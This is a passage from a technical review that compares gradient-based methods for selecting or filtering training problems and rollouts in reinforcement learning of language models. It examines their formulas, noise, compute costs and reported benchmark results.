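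LearnAlign then compares every problem with every other. Let u_i be the compressed gradient of problem i, scaled to length 1, and let w_i = p_i(1 − p_i). The score of a pair is

$$S_{ij} = w_i\, w_j\, \langle u_i, u_j \rangle$$

and the method ranks each problem by its average score over the whole pool of n problems. Because the inner product is linear, this average simplifies to

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} S_{ij} = w_i\,\langle u_i, t\rangle, \qquad t = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,u_j$$

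The vector t is a weighted average of the pool's gradients, so LearnAlign does have a target direction. It favours problems of medium difficulty whose updates would help with the rest of the pool. Comparing each problem with t once would give the same ranking as the full table of pairs.

This target makes sense if the pool resembles the task, as the GSM8K training problems resemble the GSM8K test. If most of the pool is irrelevant, t mainly represents the irrelevant problems. Yang and colleagues compared LearnAlign with GradAlign with random rewards and with lopsided pools, and LearnAlign did worse on average in both settings.

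### Length bias and the pass-rate weight

Gradients are scaled to length 1 because their length depends on the length of the answer. Li and colleagues use a version of GRPO that averages the gradients of the tokens in a rollout. If these token gradients all had length 1 and were perpendicular to each other, the average over T tokens would have length 1/√T. The gradient would then have length 0.1 for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.05 for one of 400 tokens. Without scaling, the shorter answer would get twice the inner product even if both gradients matched the target direction equally well. Real token gradients aren't perpendicular, which changes the size of the effect, but Li and colleagues cite earlier work that also found larger gradients for shorter answers.

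The bias reverses if the algorithm sums the token gradients, as in the earlier formula for g(x), instead of averaging them. The gradients in the example would then have lengths 10 and 20, and the inner product would favour the longer answer. Cosine similarity removes the bias in both cases.

The length of a gradient also partly reflects how much the policy can still gain from a problem, and Li and colleagues use the weight p(1 − p) to put this information back without the effect of answer length. In support, they prove that for a policy choosing between one right and one wrong answer, the policy gradient is

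$$\nabla J = p(1-p)\,d$$

where d is a vector that depends on the problem and the model. The length of d can still vary from one problem to the next, so two problems with the same pass rate need not have gradients of the same length.

The proof also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is about √(p(1 − p)) for large groups. Including it changes the factor from p(1 − p) to √(p(1 − p)). A problem that the policy solves once in eight attempts gets 44% of the maximum weight in LearnAlign, but would get 66% with the square root. LearnAlign therefore favours medium difficulty more strongly than this account of gradient length justifies.

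Among problems with both correct and wrong rollouts, direction still tends to matter more than the weight, which lies between 0.109 and 0.25 with eight rollouts. But the weight can change the ranking. Leaving out the length of t, which is the same for all problems, a problem with one correct rollout and a cosine of 0.3 with the target scores 0.109 × 0.3 = 0.033. A problem with four correct rollouts and a cosine of 0.15 scores slightly higher, at 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.038. A problem with a negative cosine has a negative score whatever its weight.

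### How well LearnAlign works

In the main experiments, Li and colleagues trained models on 1,000 selected problems and compared them with models trained on random problems or on the whole pool. The pool for the two larger models, DAPO-MATH-17K, contains about 17,000 problems. The figures for these models are averages over four mathematics benchmarks and one code benchmark.

| Model and pool | LearnAlign, 1,000 problems | Random, 1,000 problems | Whole pool |
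|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GSM8K | 77.5% | 75.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, DAPO-MATH-17K | 42.4% | 34.8% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DAPO-MATH-17K | 54.6% | 48.1% | 58.9% |

The GSM8K result, which the paper's abstract highlights, is the least informative. The test has 1,319 problems, so the lead over the whole pool is about six answers and could easily be chance. The lead over random selection is larger on the other pool, where LearnAlign closed about three quarters of the gap between random selection and the whole pool for the 3B model. The reported 7B average of 54.6% seems to be an error, because the five scores average 53.6%. Using 53.6%, LearnAlign closed about half of the gap for the 7B model.

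On GSM8K, Li and colleagues also tested five selection methods from supervised training, such as ranking problems by length or by how low a probability the model assigns to their solutions. None beat LearnAlign at any of four subset sizes, even though they had access to the written solutions. Accuracy with LearnAlign stayed between 77.5% and 78.7% with 1,000 to 5,000 selected problems and fell to 77.1% with 6,000, so the problems at the bottom of its ranking did not improve the model.

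Longer training closed most of the remaining gap. Each main run goes through its problems twice, so training on the whole pool takes about 17 times as many updates as training on the selected subset. When Li and colleagues trained the 3B model for 2,000 updates on the 1,000 selected problems, the model scored 83.8% on GSM8K, 67.8% on a 500-problem sample of MATH and 36.9% on the 2023 AMC. Training on the whole pool for 2,174 updates gave 83.6%, 65.8% and 31.0%. For the 7B model, after 1,000 updates each, the subset gave higher scores than the whole pool on GSM8K (90.4% to 90.0%) and the AMC (48.6% to 47.3%) and a lower score on MATH (76.7% to 77.6%). The longer subset runs used far fewer distinct problems but saved almost no training computation.

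### Which parts of LearnAlign matter

Li and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time on GSM8K to see which ones contribute. In one version, they replaced gradient similarity with feature similarity, which compares the model's internal representations of the problems.

| Version | 1,000 problems | 2,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 77.5% | 78.3% |
| Without warm-up | 76.6% | 76.6% |
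| Without pass-rate weight | 75.6% | 76.7% |
| Feature similarity instead of gradients | 75.7% | 76.6% |
| Random selection | 75.6% | 75.5% |

With 1,000 problems, selecting by gradient direction without the pass-rate weight was no better than random selection. Across all experiments, using feature similarity instead of gradients lowered scores by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Features take much less compute than gradients, so at the lower end of that range, gradients would hardly be worth the extra compute.

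The longer runs on the larger pool also tested the method with parts removed. Ranking by pass-rate weight alone scored 0.5 to 3.5 points below the complete method, and ranking by gradient direction alone scored 0.5 to 4.2 points below it. Leaving out the warm-up lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9 points. The complete method scored highest in every comparison, which suggests that both signals contribute. However, all the comparisons for a given model size use the same run of the complete method, so if that run was lucky, every removed part would look important.

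When Li and colleagues repeated the 3B experiment with three different random warm-up sets, the scores on one benchmark varied by up to 1.9 points, which is as large as most of the ablation effects on GSM8K. They took this as evidence that the method is robust to the choice of warm-up set, but it also means that a difference of one or two points in a single ablation is weak evidence.

Ranking problems by agreement with the average could select many near-duplicates. To prevent this, Li and colleagues grouped the problems into 5, 10 or 20 clusters by their features and took the best-scoring problems from each cluster. Using ten clusters raised accuracy by 1.0 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on MATH but lowered it by 0.9 on the AMC. Five clusters lowered all three scores, and twenty lowered two of them. Clusters based on features may miss the differences that matter for training.

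### Putting together a trusted set

The Countdown results cover a single puzzle, but they suggest that a developer without a validation set should consider writing a small one before relying on the pool's average.

The validation set has to cover everything the model should get better at, because the selected problems come to resemble it. When Zhu and colleagues ranked problems against the GSM8K validation set, 71 of the top 100 came from the GSM8K training data in the first round, and 99 after 800 updates. The top problems were also more similar to each other in meaning than randomly sampled problems were. Zhu and colleagues warn that this could limit generalisation and recommend using several different validation sets.

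A validation set that only partly matches the target can still help. With the 2022 AMC as the validation set, GradAlign beat random selection by 4.2 points on the 2023 AMC but by only 1.1 on the AIME, which is harder. Yang and colleagues list unrepresentative validation sets among the limitations of their method. If the target has distinct parts, using a separate validation set for each keeps the largest part from dominating, as long as each set contains enough problems the policy solves some of the time.

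A person should check the reference answers, and a program should compare the final answers where the format allows it. Yang and colleagues instead used one language model to grade answers to both the validation and training problems, so the same grading error could occur in both sets.

The validation problems also have to stay out of the candidate pool. Each validation problem contributes to the target direction, so a copy of it in the pool is likely to agree with that direction. The method may then select the copy and train on it, which brings back the memorisation seen with direct training. The final test needs problems that are in neither set, because the selection favours whatever raises the validation score.

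CROPI gives two different accounts of where its validation problems came from. In the main text and one appendix, Zhu and colleagues report that they took 20% of each targeted benchmark's test set, up to 100 problems, and excluded these problems from the reported scores. In another appendix, they state that they set aside part of the training data to prevent leakage. The first account is more detailed and fits the division into targeted and untargeted benchmarks, so it probably describes the actual experiments. If so, the targeted results apply to the favourable case in which the validation and test problems come from the same collection. Yang and colleagues used one year's AMC for validation and a later year's for testing, which is a somewhat harder test.

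## Estimating the gradients, how often to repeat it, and what it costs

Even with a good validation set, a selection method has to estimate the target direction and every candidate's gradient from a limited number of rollouts. More rollouts give better estimates but take more computation. GradAlign generates fresh rollouts to keep its scores current, but it generates so few per problem that the scores are noisy. CROPI can score a large pool with little computation because it uses stored rollouts, but it has to correct for their age.

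### How noisy the scores are

Yang and colleagues measured the noise by scoring the same problems twice with different random seeds. The candidates came from *DAPO*, the validation set was the 2022 AMC, and the model had 1.5 billion parameters. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.30 with 32 rollouts per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. They did not test 16 rollouts, the number GradAlign normally uses.

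A standard formula from psychological testing, which predicts how consistent a test becomes when it gets longer or shorter, gives a rough idea of the missing value. Let V be the variance of the candidates' true scores, meaning the scores that unlimited rollouts would give, and let E/k be the error variance with k rollouts. The correlation between two independent scorings is then

$$r_k = \frac{V}{V + E/k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{r_k}{1-r_k} = k\,\frac VE$$

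Halving the number of rollouts therefore halves r/(1 − r). At 32 rollouts this ratio is 0.30/0.70 = 0.43, so at 16 it would be 0.21, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.18. Starting from the other two measurements gives a lower correlation.

| Rollouts per problem | Measured | Predicted from 32 | Predicted from 128 | Predicted from 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | not tested | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
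| 32 | 0.30 | – | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 0.49 | 0.63 | – | 0.48 |
| 512 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.79 | – |

The measurements at 128 and 512 fit the same curve, but the one at 32 lies above it. A reasonable estimate of the correlation at 16 rollouts is therefore between 0.1 and 0.2, though this is uncertain.

The formula assumes that the error variance shrinks as 1/k. This isn't obvious for GRPO, where each rollout's advantage depends on the others in its group. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that, under a mild condition, the variance of a problem's gradient stays below a bound that shrinks at this rate. However, the cosine also divides by the length of the gradient, which is itself noisy. With fewer rollouts, it is also more common for all of a problem's rollouts to be correct or all to be wrong, which gives the problem a score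 of exactly zero.

Yang and colleagues argue that a moderate correlation, such as 0.49, is enough because GradAlign only needs a relative ranking. But errors in the scores also cause errors in the ranking, and reaching 0.49 took 128 rollouts, eight times the usual number.

### Why a noisy score can still help

A better defence of 16 rollouts is that GradAlign keeps a quarter of the candidates, so it doesn't have to find the few best ones. Suppose true and estimated scores are normally distributed and two scorings of the same candidates correlate at 0.11. An estimated score then correlates with the true score at √0.11, or about 0.33. This is higher than 0.11 because the true score contains no sampling error.

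If the method keeps the top quarter by estimated score, about 39% of the selected problems belong to the true top quarter and about 13% to the true bottom quarter. Random selection would give 25% each. The selected problems' average true score is 0.42 standard deviations above the pool's average, compared with 1.27 for a perfect ranking, so the noisy score achieves about a third of the possible improvement. Many individual choices are wrong, but the average over 1,280 selected problems is very stable, whereas an average over ten would depend much more on luck.

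Under the same model's assumptions, GradAlign's standard setting is close to the best way to divide its rollouts. One round generates 16 rollouts for each of 5,120 candidate problems, or 81,920 in total, and keeps 1,280 problems. With the same total, scoring 2,560 candidates with 32 rollouts each would give more accurate scores, but the method would have to keep half of the candidates, and the improvement would fall to 0.35 standard deviations. Scoring 10,240 candidates with 8 rollouts each would give an improvement of 0.39.

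The correlation also depends on the pool. The *DAPO* problems are all mathematical, so their true scores may not differ much. In a pool that mixes relevant with irrelevant problems, or reliable rewards with random ones, V is probably larger, and the same 16 rollouts would separate the candidates better.

### Spending rollouts on the target

The target direction is less noisy than a candidate's gradient because it averages over many problems. Suppose the error in one problem's gradient is ten times as long as the gradient shared by the whole task. In a space with billions of dimensions, random errors are almost perpendicular to the shared gradient and to each other, so the estimate from a single problem has a cosine of 1/√101 ≈ 0.10 with the shared gradient. Averaging over 200 problems divides the squared error by 200, which raises the cosine to 1/√1.5 ≈ 0.82. With ten problems, it would be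 0.30.

The earlier error formula for the target direction implies that a fixed number of rollouts is better spread over more problems than used for more attempts at the same ones. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compared one rollout on each problem in a batch with eight rollouts on each of an eighth as many problems. Using eight rollouts per problem consistently gave a noisier average gradient, and the gap was larger when the problems came from several domains. The experiment computed its baselines from eight separate rollouts per problem, but GRPO has no separate baseline, so it needs enough rollouts per problem to get both correct and wrong answers.

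Trusted problems are scarce, however, and once a method uses all of them, only more rollouts can reduce the noise further. Adding these takes relatively little compute, since going from 16 to 64 rollouts on each of 200 validation problems adds 9,600 rollouts per round, while the same change for 5,120 candidates adds 245,760.

### Reusing the starting model's rollouts

For the candidates, generating the rollouts takes most of the time. Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5B model with a batch size of 128 and rollouts of up to 8,192 tokens. In each training step, generating the rollouts took 320 seconds and computing the gradients took 36. Generation is slower because the model produces one token at a time and has to read its weights from memory again for each one, whereas it can process all the tokens of a finished rollout in parallel.

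CROPI therefore generates eight rollouts per problem with the starting model, stores them with their rewards, and uses them for every later round of selection. The rollouts are then off-policy, meaning that they come from an earlier policy than the one whose gradient the method needs. To correct for this, CROPI weights each token by how much its probability has changed:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{T_j}\sum_{t=1}^{T_j} \rho_{j,t}\,A_j\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{j,t}), \qquad \rho_{j,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{j,t})}{\pi_0(y_{j,t})}$$

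Here y_{j,t} is token t of rollout j, T_j is the rollout's length and π₀ is the starting model. Each probability is conditional on the problem and the preceding tokens. If a token has a probability of 0.2 under the starting model and 0.3 under the current model, its gradient gets a weight of 1.5.

An exact correction would instead weight the whole rollout by the product of these ratios, which can become extreme. If the probability of each token in a 1,000-token answer has risen by 1% of its old value, the product is about 21,000, and if it has fallen by 1%, the product is about 0.00004. A few rollouts would then dominate the estimate. Token-level weights avoid this but introduce a bias, because they don't account for how often the current policy would reach the same point in an answer. The advantages also still come from the starting model, even if the policy now solves the problem much more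 often.

The approximation works only while the two policies are similar. Zhu and colleagues train with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, and they report that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, usually stays below 0.1 in such training. They don't analyse the size of the remaining error. GradAlign's experiments use no drift penalty, so stored rollouts would be less reliable there.

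Yang and colleagues give two reasons for generating fresh rollouts. First, importance weights have high variance once the policies diverge, which mainly affects the exact correction. Second, the policy may learn methods that appear in none of the stored rollouts. This second problem also affects CROPI, because no weighting can recover the gradient of an answer that the starting model never produced.

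Using stored rollouts also permanently excludes some problems. If all eight rollouts for a problem were correct or all were wrong, its advantages are zero in every round. This left about 19,000 of the 47,000 problems to score for the 1.5B model. A problem with an initial pass rate of 5% has a 66% chance of eight failures, so CROPI excludes most such problems even if the policy later learns to solve them half the time. CROPI's top 10% of the whole pool is therefore about the top quarter of the problems it can score.

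### How well the stored rollouts work

To test the estimator, Zhu and colleagues computed gradients for 50 problems using the policy after 200 updates, once from fresh rollouts and once from stored ones. The cosine between each problem's two gradients was above 0.6 for 40 of the problems.

This apparently close agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the gradients of different problems are. If all the gradients share a large common component, the two estimates can have a high cosine even if they contain little information about the individual problem. A second check fits this explanation. For each problem, Zhu and colleagues ranked the others by gradient similarity, once using fresh rollouts and once using stored ones, and compared the top tenth of each ranking. The two sets had only 28.8% of their problems in common (between one and two out of five neighbours), compared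 with about 10% by chance.

Old rollouts may not be the only reason for this low agreement. With eight rollouts per problem, two sets of fresh rollouts would also give different rankings, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how different. The actual selection task is also easier, because it compares candidates with an average over many validation problems and keeps a larger share of the candidates.

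The test was favourable to CROPI in other respects. It included only problems that both the starting model and the later policy solved some of the time, and it took place after only 200 updates. The main run with this model lasted 1,000 updates, and its last selection came after 800, when the policy had had more time to move away from the stored rollouts.

### Compressing the gradients

The gradient of a 1.5B model takes about 3 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so storing one for each of 19,000 problems would take 57 terabytes. Like LearnAlign, CROPI compresses the gradients by random projection, which in exact arithmetic works however many numbers the gradient contains.

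In practice, projecting the full gradients did not work. Zhu and colleagues computed gradients for another 50 problems and measured how many of each problem's top tenth of neighbours were still in the top tenth after projection. Only about 13% were, little better than chance. When they first discarded a random 90% of the coordinates and projected the rest, nearly 80% stayed in the top tenth. The pattern was the same for a 3B model.

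Discarding coordinates removes information, so the improvement must have another cause. Zhu and colleagues suspect rounding errors, because they compute in a 16-bit format with a precision of about three decimal digits. In that format, a sum of more than a billion small terms can lose much of its accuracy, and a shorter sum loses less. Repeating the projection with 32-bit numbers would test this explanation directly, but they don't report doing so. Their training runs used 1% of the coordinates, not the 10% that kept nearly 80% of the neighbours.

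GradAlign avoids the problem by computing the target direction first, so it can compare each candidate's gradient with the target and then discard the gradient immediately. CROPI could in principle do the same, since it has at most four target directions in any experiment. LearnAlign can't, because it needs the pool's average gradient, which is available only after all the gradients have been computed. Without compressed copies, it would have to compute them twice, which Yang and colleagues say would double its overhead.

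### Selecting once or repeatedly

CROPI divides training into phases of 200 updates, or 100 for the 1.5B model that already produced long chains of reasoning. At the start of each phase, it scores the pool with the current policy and selects a new 10% of it. With 128 problems per update, a phase of 200 updates goes through the roughly 4,700 selected problems more than five times. GradAlign normally uses each selected problem once.

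The 1.5B experiments compare repeated selection with several alternatives. The figures are average accuracies on the two targeted benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. Every method except the first trains on 10% of the pool at a time.

| Training problems | 500 updates | 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 68.04% | 69.42% |
| Random tenth, new in each phase | 67.29% | 68.04% |
| Highest influence, selected once | 68.56% | 68.70% |
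| Highest p(1 − p), selected once | 68.31% | 69.07% |
| Pass rate between 0 and 1, selected once | 68.35% | 69.26% |
| CROPI, selected in each phase | 69.49% | 70.26% |

After 500 updates, the policy trained on problems selected once by influence was slightly ahead of the one trained on the whole pool. In the next 500 updates it gained only 0.14 points and fell behind. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to influence scores that no longer fit the policy. Another possible reason is repetition, since 1,000 updates go through the same 4,700 problems about 27 times.

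The pass-rate filter makes repetition a less likely explanation, because it also kept a fixed tenth of the pool yet reached 69.26%, almost as high as training on the whole pool. The filter only requires that the starting model solved a problem some of the time. Far more problems meet that condition than fit into a tenth of the pool, so the final choice among them was presumably random. A single round of gradient-based selection thus did worse than a method that needs no gradients, so CROPI's advantage in this experiment depends on repeating the selection.

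The comparison with random tenths probably exaggerates that advantage. CROPI is 2.2 points ahead, but the random tenths come from the whole pool. About 60% of the problems in that pool had eight identical rewards at the start, and many of those would at first produce no update. CROPI never selects these problems. The pass-rate filter excludes them too, and CROPI leads it by only 1.0 point. A random tenth of the remaining 19,000 problems, redrawn in each phase, would have been a better control.

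Other evidence suggests that scores go out of date. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) divides problems into those with high, low and zero utility for training and reports that a large fraction changed class between updates 500 and 1,000. Selection based only on past results kept fewer and fewer useful problems as training went on. CROPI's selections also changed as the policy improved, moving to problems that had been harder at the start. The starting model's pass rate on the 100 top-ranked problems for MATH was 75% for those selected in the first round but only about 53% for those selected in later rounds. The current policy's pass rate on its top-ranked problems rose from 75% to 87%.

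LearnAlign's results are a counterexample, showing that selecting once can work for more than a thousand updates. Li and colleagues selected 1,000 problems after a short warm-up, and the policy trained on them reached 64.22% accuracy after 1,040 updates, above the highest accuracy from training on the whole pool. Accuracy then stayed stable. The two methods differ in pool, target and warm-up, so these experiments can't show which difference matters.

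### Whether CROPI saves time

On the 1.5B model, CROPI needed 2.66 times fewer updates than training on the whole pool. Selection also takes time, as measured on a machine with eight H100 processors.

| Model | Problems scored | Selection per phase | Training per phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 19,000 | 1.2 hours | 5.2 hours (200 updates) |
| 7B | 18,000 | 2.6 hours | 9.6 hours (200 updates) |
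| 1.5B, long reasoning | 17,000 | 3.4 hours | 13.7 hours (100 updates) |

Selection adds about a quarter to the training time, even though it generates no new rollouts. For the 1.5B model, training takes 5.2 of every 6.4 hours, so counting selection time reduces the speed-up from 2.66 to the overall 2.16 that Zhu and colleagues report (2.66 × 5.2/6.4). This calculation leaves out the time needed to generate the stored rollouts.

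The initial eight rollouts for each of 47,000 problems total 376,000, about as many as 367 training updates generate with 128 problems and eight rollouts each. An update takes about 94 seconds on average. If generation accounts for between half and nine tenths of that time, the initial rollouts take about 5 to 9 hours.

Suppose that training on the whole pool takes 1,000 updates, or 26 hours. CROPI would reach the same accuracy after 376 updates, which take about 12 hours including selection. Counting the initial rollouts would raise the total to between 17 and 21 hours and reduce the speed-up from 2.16 to between 1.3 and 1.5. The real speed-up may be higher, because generating many rollouts at once is more efficient than generating them in separate training steps, and a developer can reuse the stored rollouts for several training runs. Zhu and colleagues point out that other selection methods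 also need initial rollouts, but the speed-up is relative to training on the whole pool, which doesn't need them.

Zhu and colleagues also compared accuracy after fixed amounts of time, but they do not state whether the hours include the initial rollouts. CROPI reached 68.65% after 12 hours and 69.91% after 24, while training on the whole pool reached 67.73% and 69.34%. When they extended both runs to 2,000 updates, CROPI peaked at 71.05% after 1,130 updates, and training on the whole pool peaked at 70.17% after 1,790. Accuracy rises so slowly late in training that a lead of less than one point can correspond to many hours. Such a lead could also be partly chance, and they report no repeated runs that would show how much.

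Generating fresh rollouts for the whole pool would have made CROPI's frequent rescoring impractical. By the same estimate, it would have taken 5 to 9 hours per phase, about as long as the training itself or longer. Fresh rollouts are practical for GradAlign because it scores a smaller pool in each round and uses far more computation to train on each selected problem.

### What GradAlign costs

Yang and colleagues measure GradAlign's overhead by dividing the number of rollouts used for selection by the number used for training. In the standard setting, this gives

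$$\frac{5{,}120\times16 + 200\times16}{1{,}280\times128} = \frac{85{,}120}{163{,}840} \approx 52\%$$

Their text, however, puts the overhead at about 65%, based on a more detailed count of arithmetic operations. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations and computing its gradient about 6N. Yang and colleagues count both for the candidates, 8N in total, but only the 6N for the 163,840 training rollouts. Omitting the generation of the training rollouts makes the denominator too small, which overstates the overhead. The terms they list give about 69% rather than 65%. Counting generation for all rollouts gives 52% again.

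The 52% also holds for computing time, as long as a selection rollout takes about as much time as a training rollout. Both need generation and a gradient, so the ratio doesn't depend on how the time divides between those steps or on the size of the model.

It does depend heavily on the number of rollouts. In the experiment with random rewards, Yang and colleagues list 64 rollouts for gradient estimation instead of 16. The symbol for this number in their table refers to the validation problems, and the table has no separate entry for the candidate problems.

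| Setting | Overhead |
|---|---|
| Standard: 16 selection rollouts, 128 training rollouts | 52% |
| 64 rollouts for validation problems only | 58% |
| 64 rollouts for validation problems and candidates | 208% |
| Standard selection, but 16 training rollouts | 416% |

In the last case, selection would take four times as much computation as training. The overhead in the standard setting is moderate partly because training takes so much computation. *SALT* (2026) found that the number of effectively independent update signals levels off as the group of rollouts for a problem grows, because the rollouts' gradients concentrate in a few directions. If 128 training rollouts are more than a problem needs, a developer could train with fewer, and GradAlign's overhead would then be larger relative to training.

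Stricter selection also takes more compute. If each selected problem is used in one update, keeping 25% of the candidates means scoring four for every problem used, while keeping 5%, as in the Countdown experiment, means scoring 20. With 16 selection rollouts and 128 training rollouts per problem, scoring the candidates alone would add 250% to the training rollouts. Using each selected problem several times would reduce this overhead, but the scores would be older by the time of the later updates. In the standard setting, selecting every 100 updates instead of every ten, with the same number of candidates, would cut the overhead from 52% to about 5%. Each selected problem would then be used in ten updates, some of them nearly 100 updates after it was scored.

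For two of the WebInstruct experiments, Yang and colleagues also filtered the pool before selection, keeping only problems with pass rates between 20% and 80%. Measuring these pass rates also requires rollouts, which the overhead formula doesn't include.

Yang and colleagues compare the methods after equal numbers of updates. At an overhead of 52%, 100 updates with GradAlign take as much computation as 152 with random selection. For competition mathematics with WebInstruct, the extra updates probably wouldn't change the outcome, because accuracy with random selection began to fall after 120 updates. In other settings, GradAlign's lead might shrink if random selection were given the same computation.

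Pass-rate filtering and GradAlign both need the candidates' rollouts, but GradAlign also needs their gradients. Scoring with GradAlign therefore takes four times as many operations as pass-rate filtering. It takes only about 11% more time, based on the timings Zhu and colleagues measured for a 1.5B model, because generating the rollouts takes nearly nine times as long as computing the gradients. A developer who already generates fresh rollouts to filter by pass rate could therefore add gradient scores in little extra time.

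Selection with GradAlign needs less memory than training, so memory is not an obstacle. During selection, GradAlign holds the model's weights, the target direction and one candidate gradient. At two bytes per number, these take about 6 bytes per parameter, while a training update with AdamW takes about 16. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is about 48 gigabytes for selection and 128 for training.

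Scoring would take less compute if it used gradients for only part of the model. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) uses only the output layer, which converts the model's internal state into token probabilities, and reports that this takes a small fraction of the compute needed for full gradients. CROPI would benefit most because its selection time goes to computing gradients, while GradAlign would still need to generate the rollouts. However, the paper uses the gradients to adjust the rewards of correct answers, so its results don't show whether output-layer gradients would rank training problems in the same order as full ones.

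## Dropping single answers instead of whole problems

Yang and colleagues average the gradients of all rollouts on a problem before comparing the result with the target, which can obscure what each rollout contributes. Suppose the target direction is (1, 0) and four rollouts contribute (2, 0), (−1, 1), (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0). Their average is (0.5, 0.25), which has a cosine of 0.89 with the target, so GradAlign would probably keep the problem. Training would then include the second rollout, even though its gradient points away from the target.

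Other methods filter after the policy has generated its rollouts. They compute a separate gradient for each answer and, before the update, remove answers whose gradients point against the target. This can catch answers that reach the correct result by faulty reasoning. Such an answer earns the same reward as a sound one, but its text is different, so its gradient is too.

Filtering answers also avoids one source of noise. GradAlign uses 16 rollouts to predict the effect of training on 128 others. A method that filters answers scores the same answers it trains on, so each gradient is that answer's actual contribution to the next update, and only the target direction still has sampling error.

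Filtering single answers saves no rollouts, because the policy has to generate an answer before the method can score it. In Zhu and colleagues' runs with a 1.5B model, computing gradients took only about a tenth of the time in each step. Removing half the answers would therefore save at most about 5% of the time, and scoring them first would use up that saving.

### Using the batch as its own target

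Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, developed iterative influence-based filtering (IIF) for PPO. They tested it mainly on simulated control tasks, where a record is one action in one situation. Each round has four steps:

1. The policy acts in the environment and fills a buffer, typically with 2,048 records. PPO's second network estimates the advantage of each action.
2. IIF averages the policy gradients of all records in the buffer. This average is the target direction.
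3. It scores each record by the inner product of the record's gradient with the target.
4. It removes a set share of the records with negative scores, starting with the lowest, and PPO trains on the rest. The new policy then collects a new buffer.

IIF therefore needs no validation set, but it relies on most records in the buffer being correct. Suppose 10% of the records have advantages with the wrong sign and are otherwise like the rest. Their gradients reduce the average gradient to 80% of its length but don't change its direction, so the faulty records get negative scores. If 60% had the wrong sign, the average would point in the opposite direction and IIF would remove the good records.

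Hu and colleagues studied what makes records harmful in FrozenLake, a game of crossing a small grid without falling into holes. They re-estimated the advantages by averaging over many attempts and found that the original advantages of the lowest-scoring records were often far off or had the wrong sign. For example, PPO's second network had given positive advantages to moves away from the goal.

Across six control tasks, IIF needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance. Removing records at random made training worse, so the gain did not come from using less data. However, Hu and colleagues tried removing different shares of the records and reported the best result for each task, so a developer should expect somewhat weaker results on a new task. The filter also failed when PPO itself stalled, as in one round of a driving simulation where filtering lowered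 performance further.

IIF also sped up training of GPT-Neo, an older 2.7-billion-parameter language model, to continue text without toxic language. Here a record is a complete 30-token continuation, and a classifier provides the reward. IIF removed about half the data, which cut the time per round from 88 to 45 seconds. It matched ordinary PPO in about a third of the rounds and a sixth of the time.

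Most of this saving would disappear with long reasoning, because generation would take up much more of each round. Here, generating and grading the short continuations took less than 2 seconds per round, while the updates took 86 seconds under ordinary PPO because each round went through its data four times. The result also depended on the target used to select data. The average described above ended up no better than ordinary PPO, and IIF's advantage came from a version that gives more weight to the classifier's score for the whole continuation.

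### Human-written solutions as the target

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) applied the idea to reasoning problems. Its method, Influence-Guided PPO (I-PPO), takes its target from human-written worked solutions in a dataset's official validation set or, if there is none, in a random 10% of its training data.

In each round, the policy generates eight answers to each of 64 questions. I-PPO then computes the parameter change that would most increase the probability of the human solutions, and scores each of the 512 answers by the inner product of its PPO update with this change. It removes every answer with a negative score and weights the others in proportion to their scores, with an average weight of 1. If four answers score 4, 1, 1 and −2, it removes the last and gives the others weights of 2, 0.5 and 0.5.

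Weighting makes gradient length count twice in the update. If two answers' gradients align equally well with the target but one is twice as long, the longer one also gets twice the weight, so it moves the policy four times as far.

With human solutions as the target, a positive score means, by the first-order argument, that training on an answer should make those solutions more likely, not that it should make the policy more accurate. A correct answer that uses a different valid method can get a negative score because training on it moves the policy away from how people wrote their solutions.

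Shu and colleagues trained five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, physics and everyday social reasoning. Accuracy on MATH changed as follows when they used I-PPO instead of ordinary PPO.

| Model | Share of answers correct | Most common answer correct | At least one answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-1B | 15.3% → 19.0% | 20.4% → 23.8% | 47.6% → 49.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 29.4% → 38.7% | 40.7% → 45.1% | 55.6% → 59.1% |
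| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.8% → 51.6% | 61.2% → 66.9% | 76.4% → 79.6% |
| Phi-3-4B | 41.4% → 46.5% | 49.9% → 52.9% | 65.4% → 67.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 38.7% → 43.4% | 52.1% → 55.3% | 72.8% → 72.8% |

The I-PPO paper reports statistically significant gains in 36 of 45 comparisons across three of the datasets. But the standard errors come from five runs of each trained model, which suggests that each model was trained once and tested five times. If so, the significance tests leave out the variation between training runs. I-PPO also had access to human solutions that PPO did not use during reinforcement learning. Comparing I-PPO with a version of PPO trained directly on these solutions would show how much the filtering contributes.

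Scoring takes 0.12 seconds per answer, or about a minute per round, but Shu and colleagues report a shorter total training time. Late in training, more answers have negative scores, so the updates use less data, and training stops when no positive scores remain.

### Does the filter find faulty reasoning?

To check which correct answers I-PPO removes, Shu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasoning in correct answers. In one removed answer about the angles of a triangle, the policy wrote that 180 − 60 − 120 is 40 and used the 40 to get the correct result. Such false logic appeared in 1.7% to 9.1% of correct mathematics answers with negative scores, depending on the model, and in 0.6% to 3.6% of those with positive scores. It was two to three times as common in the negative group.

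These rates are low compared with the error rate of the labels. GPT-4o's labels matched those of human raters on 93 of 100 answers, and in three of the four disagreements that Shu and colleagues print, GPT-4o flagged false logic where the humans found none. Random labelling errors would not create a difference between the two groups, but they make the size of the difference uncertain.

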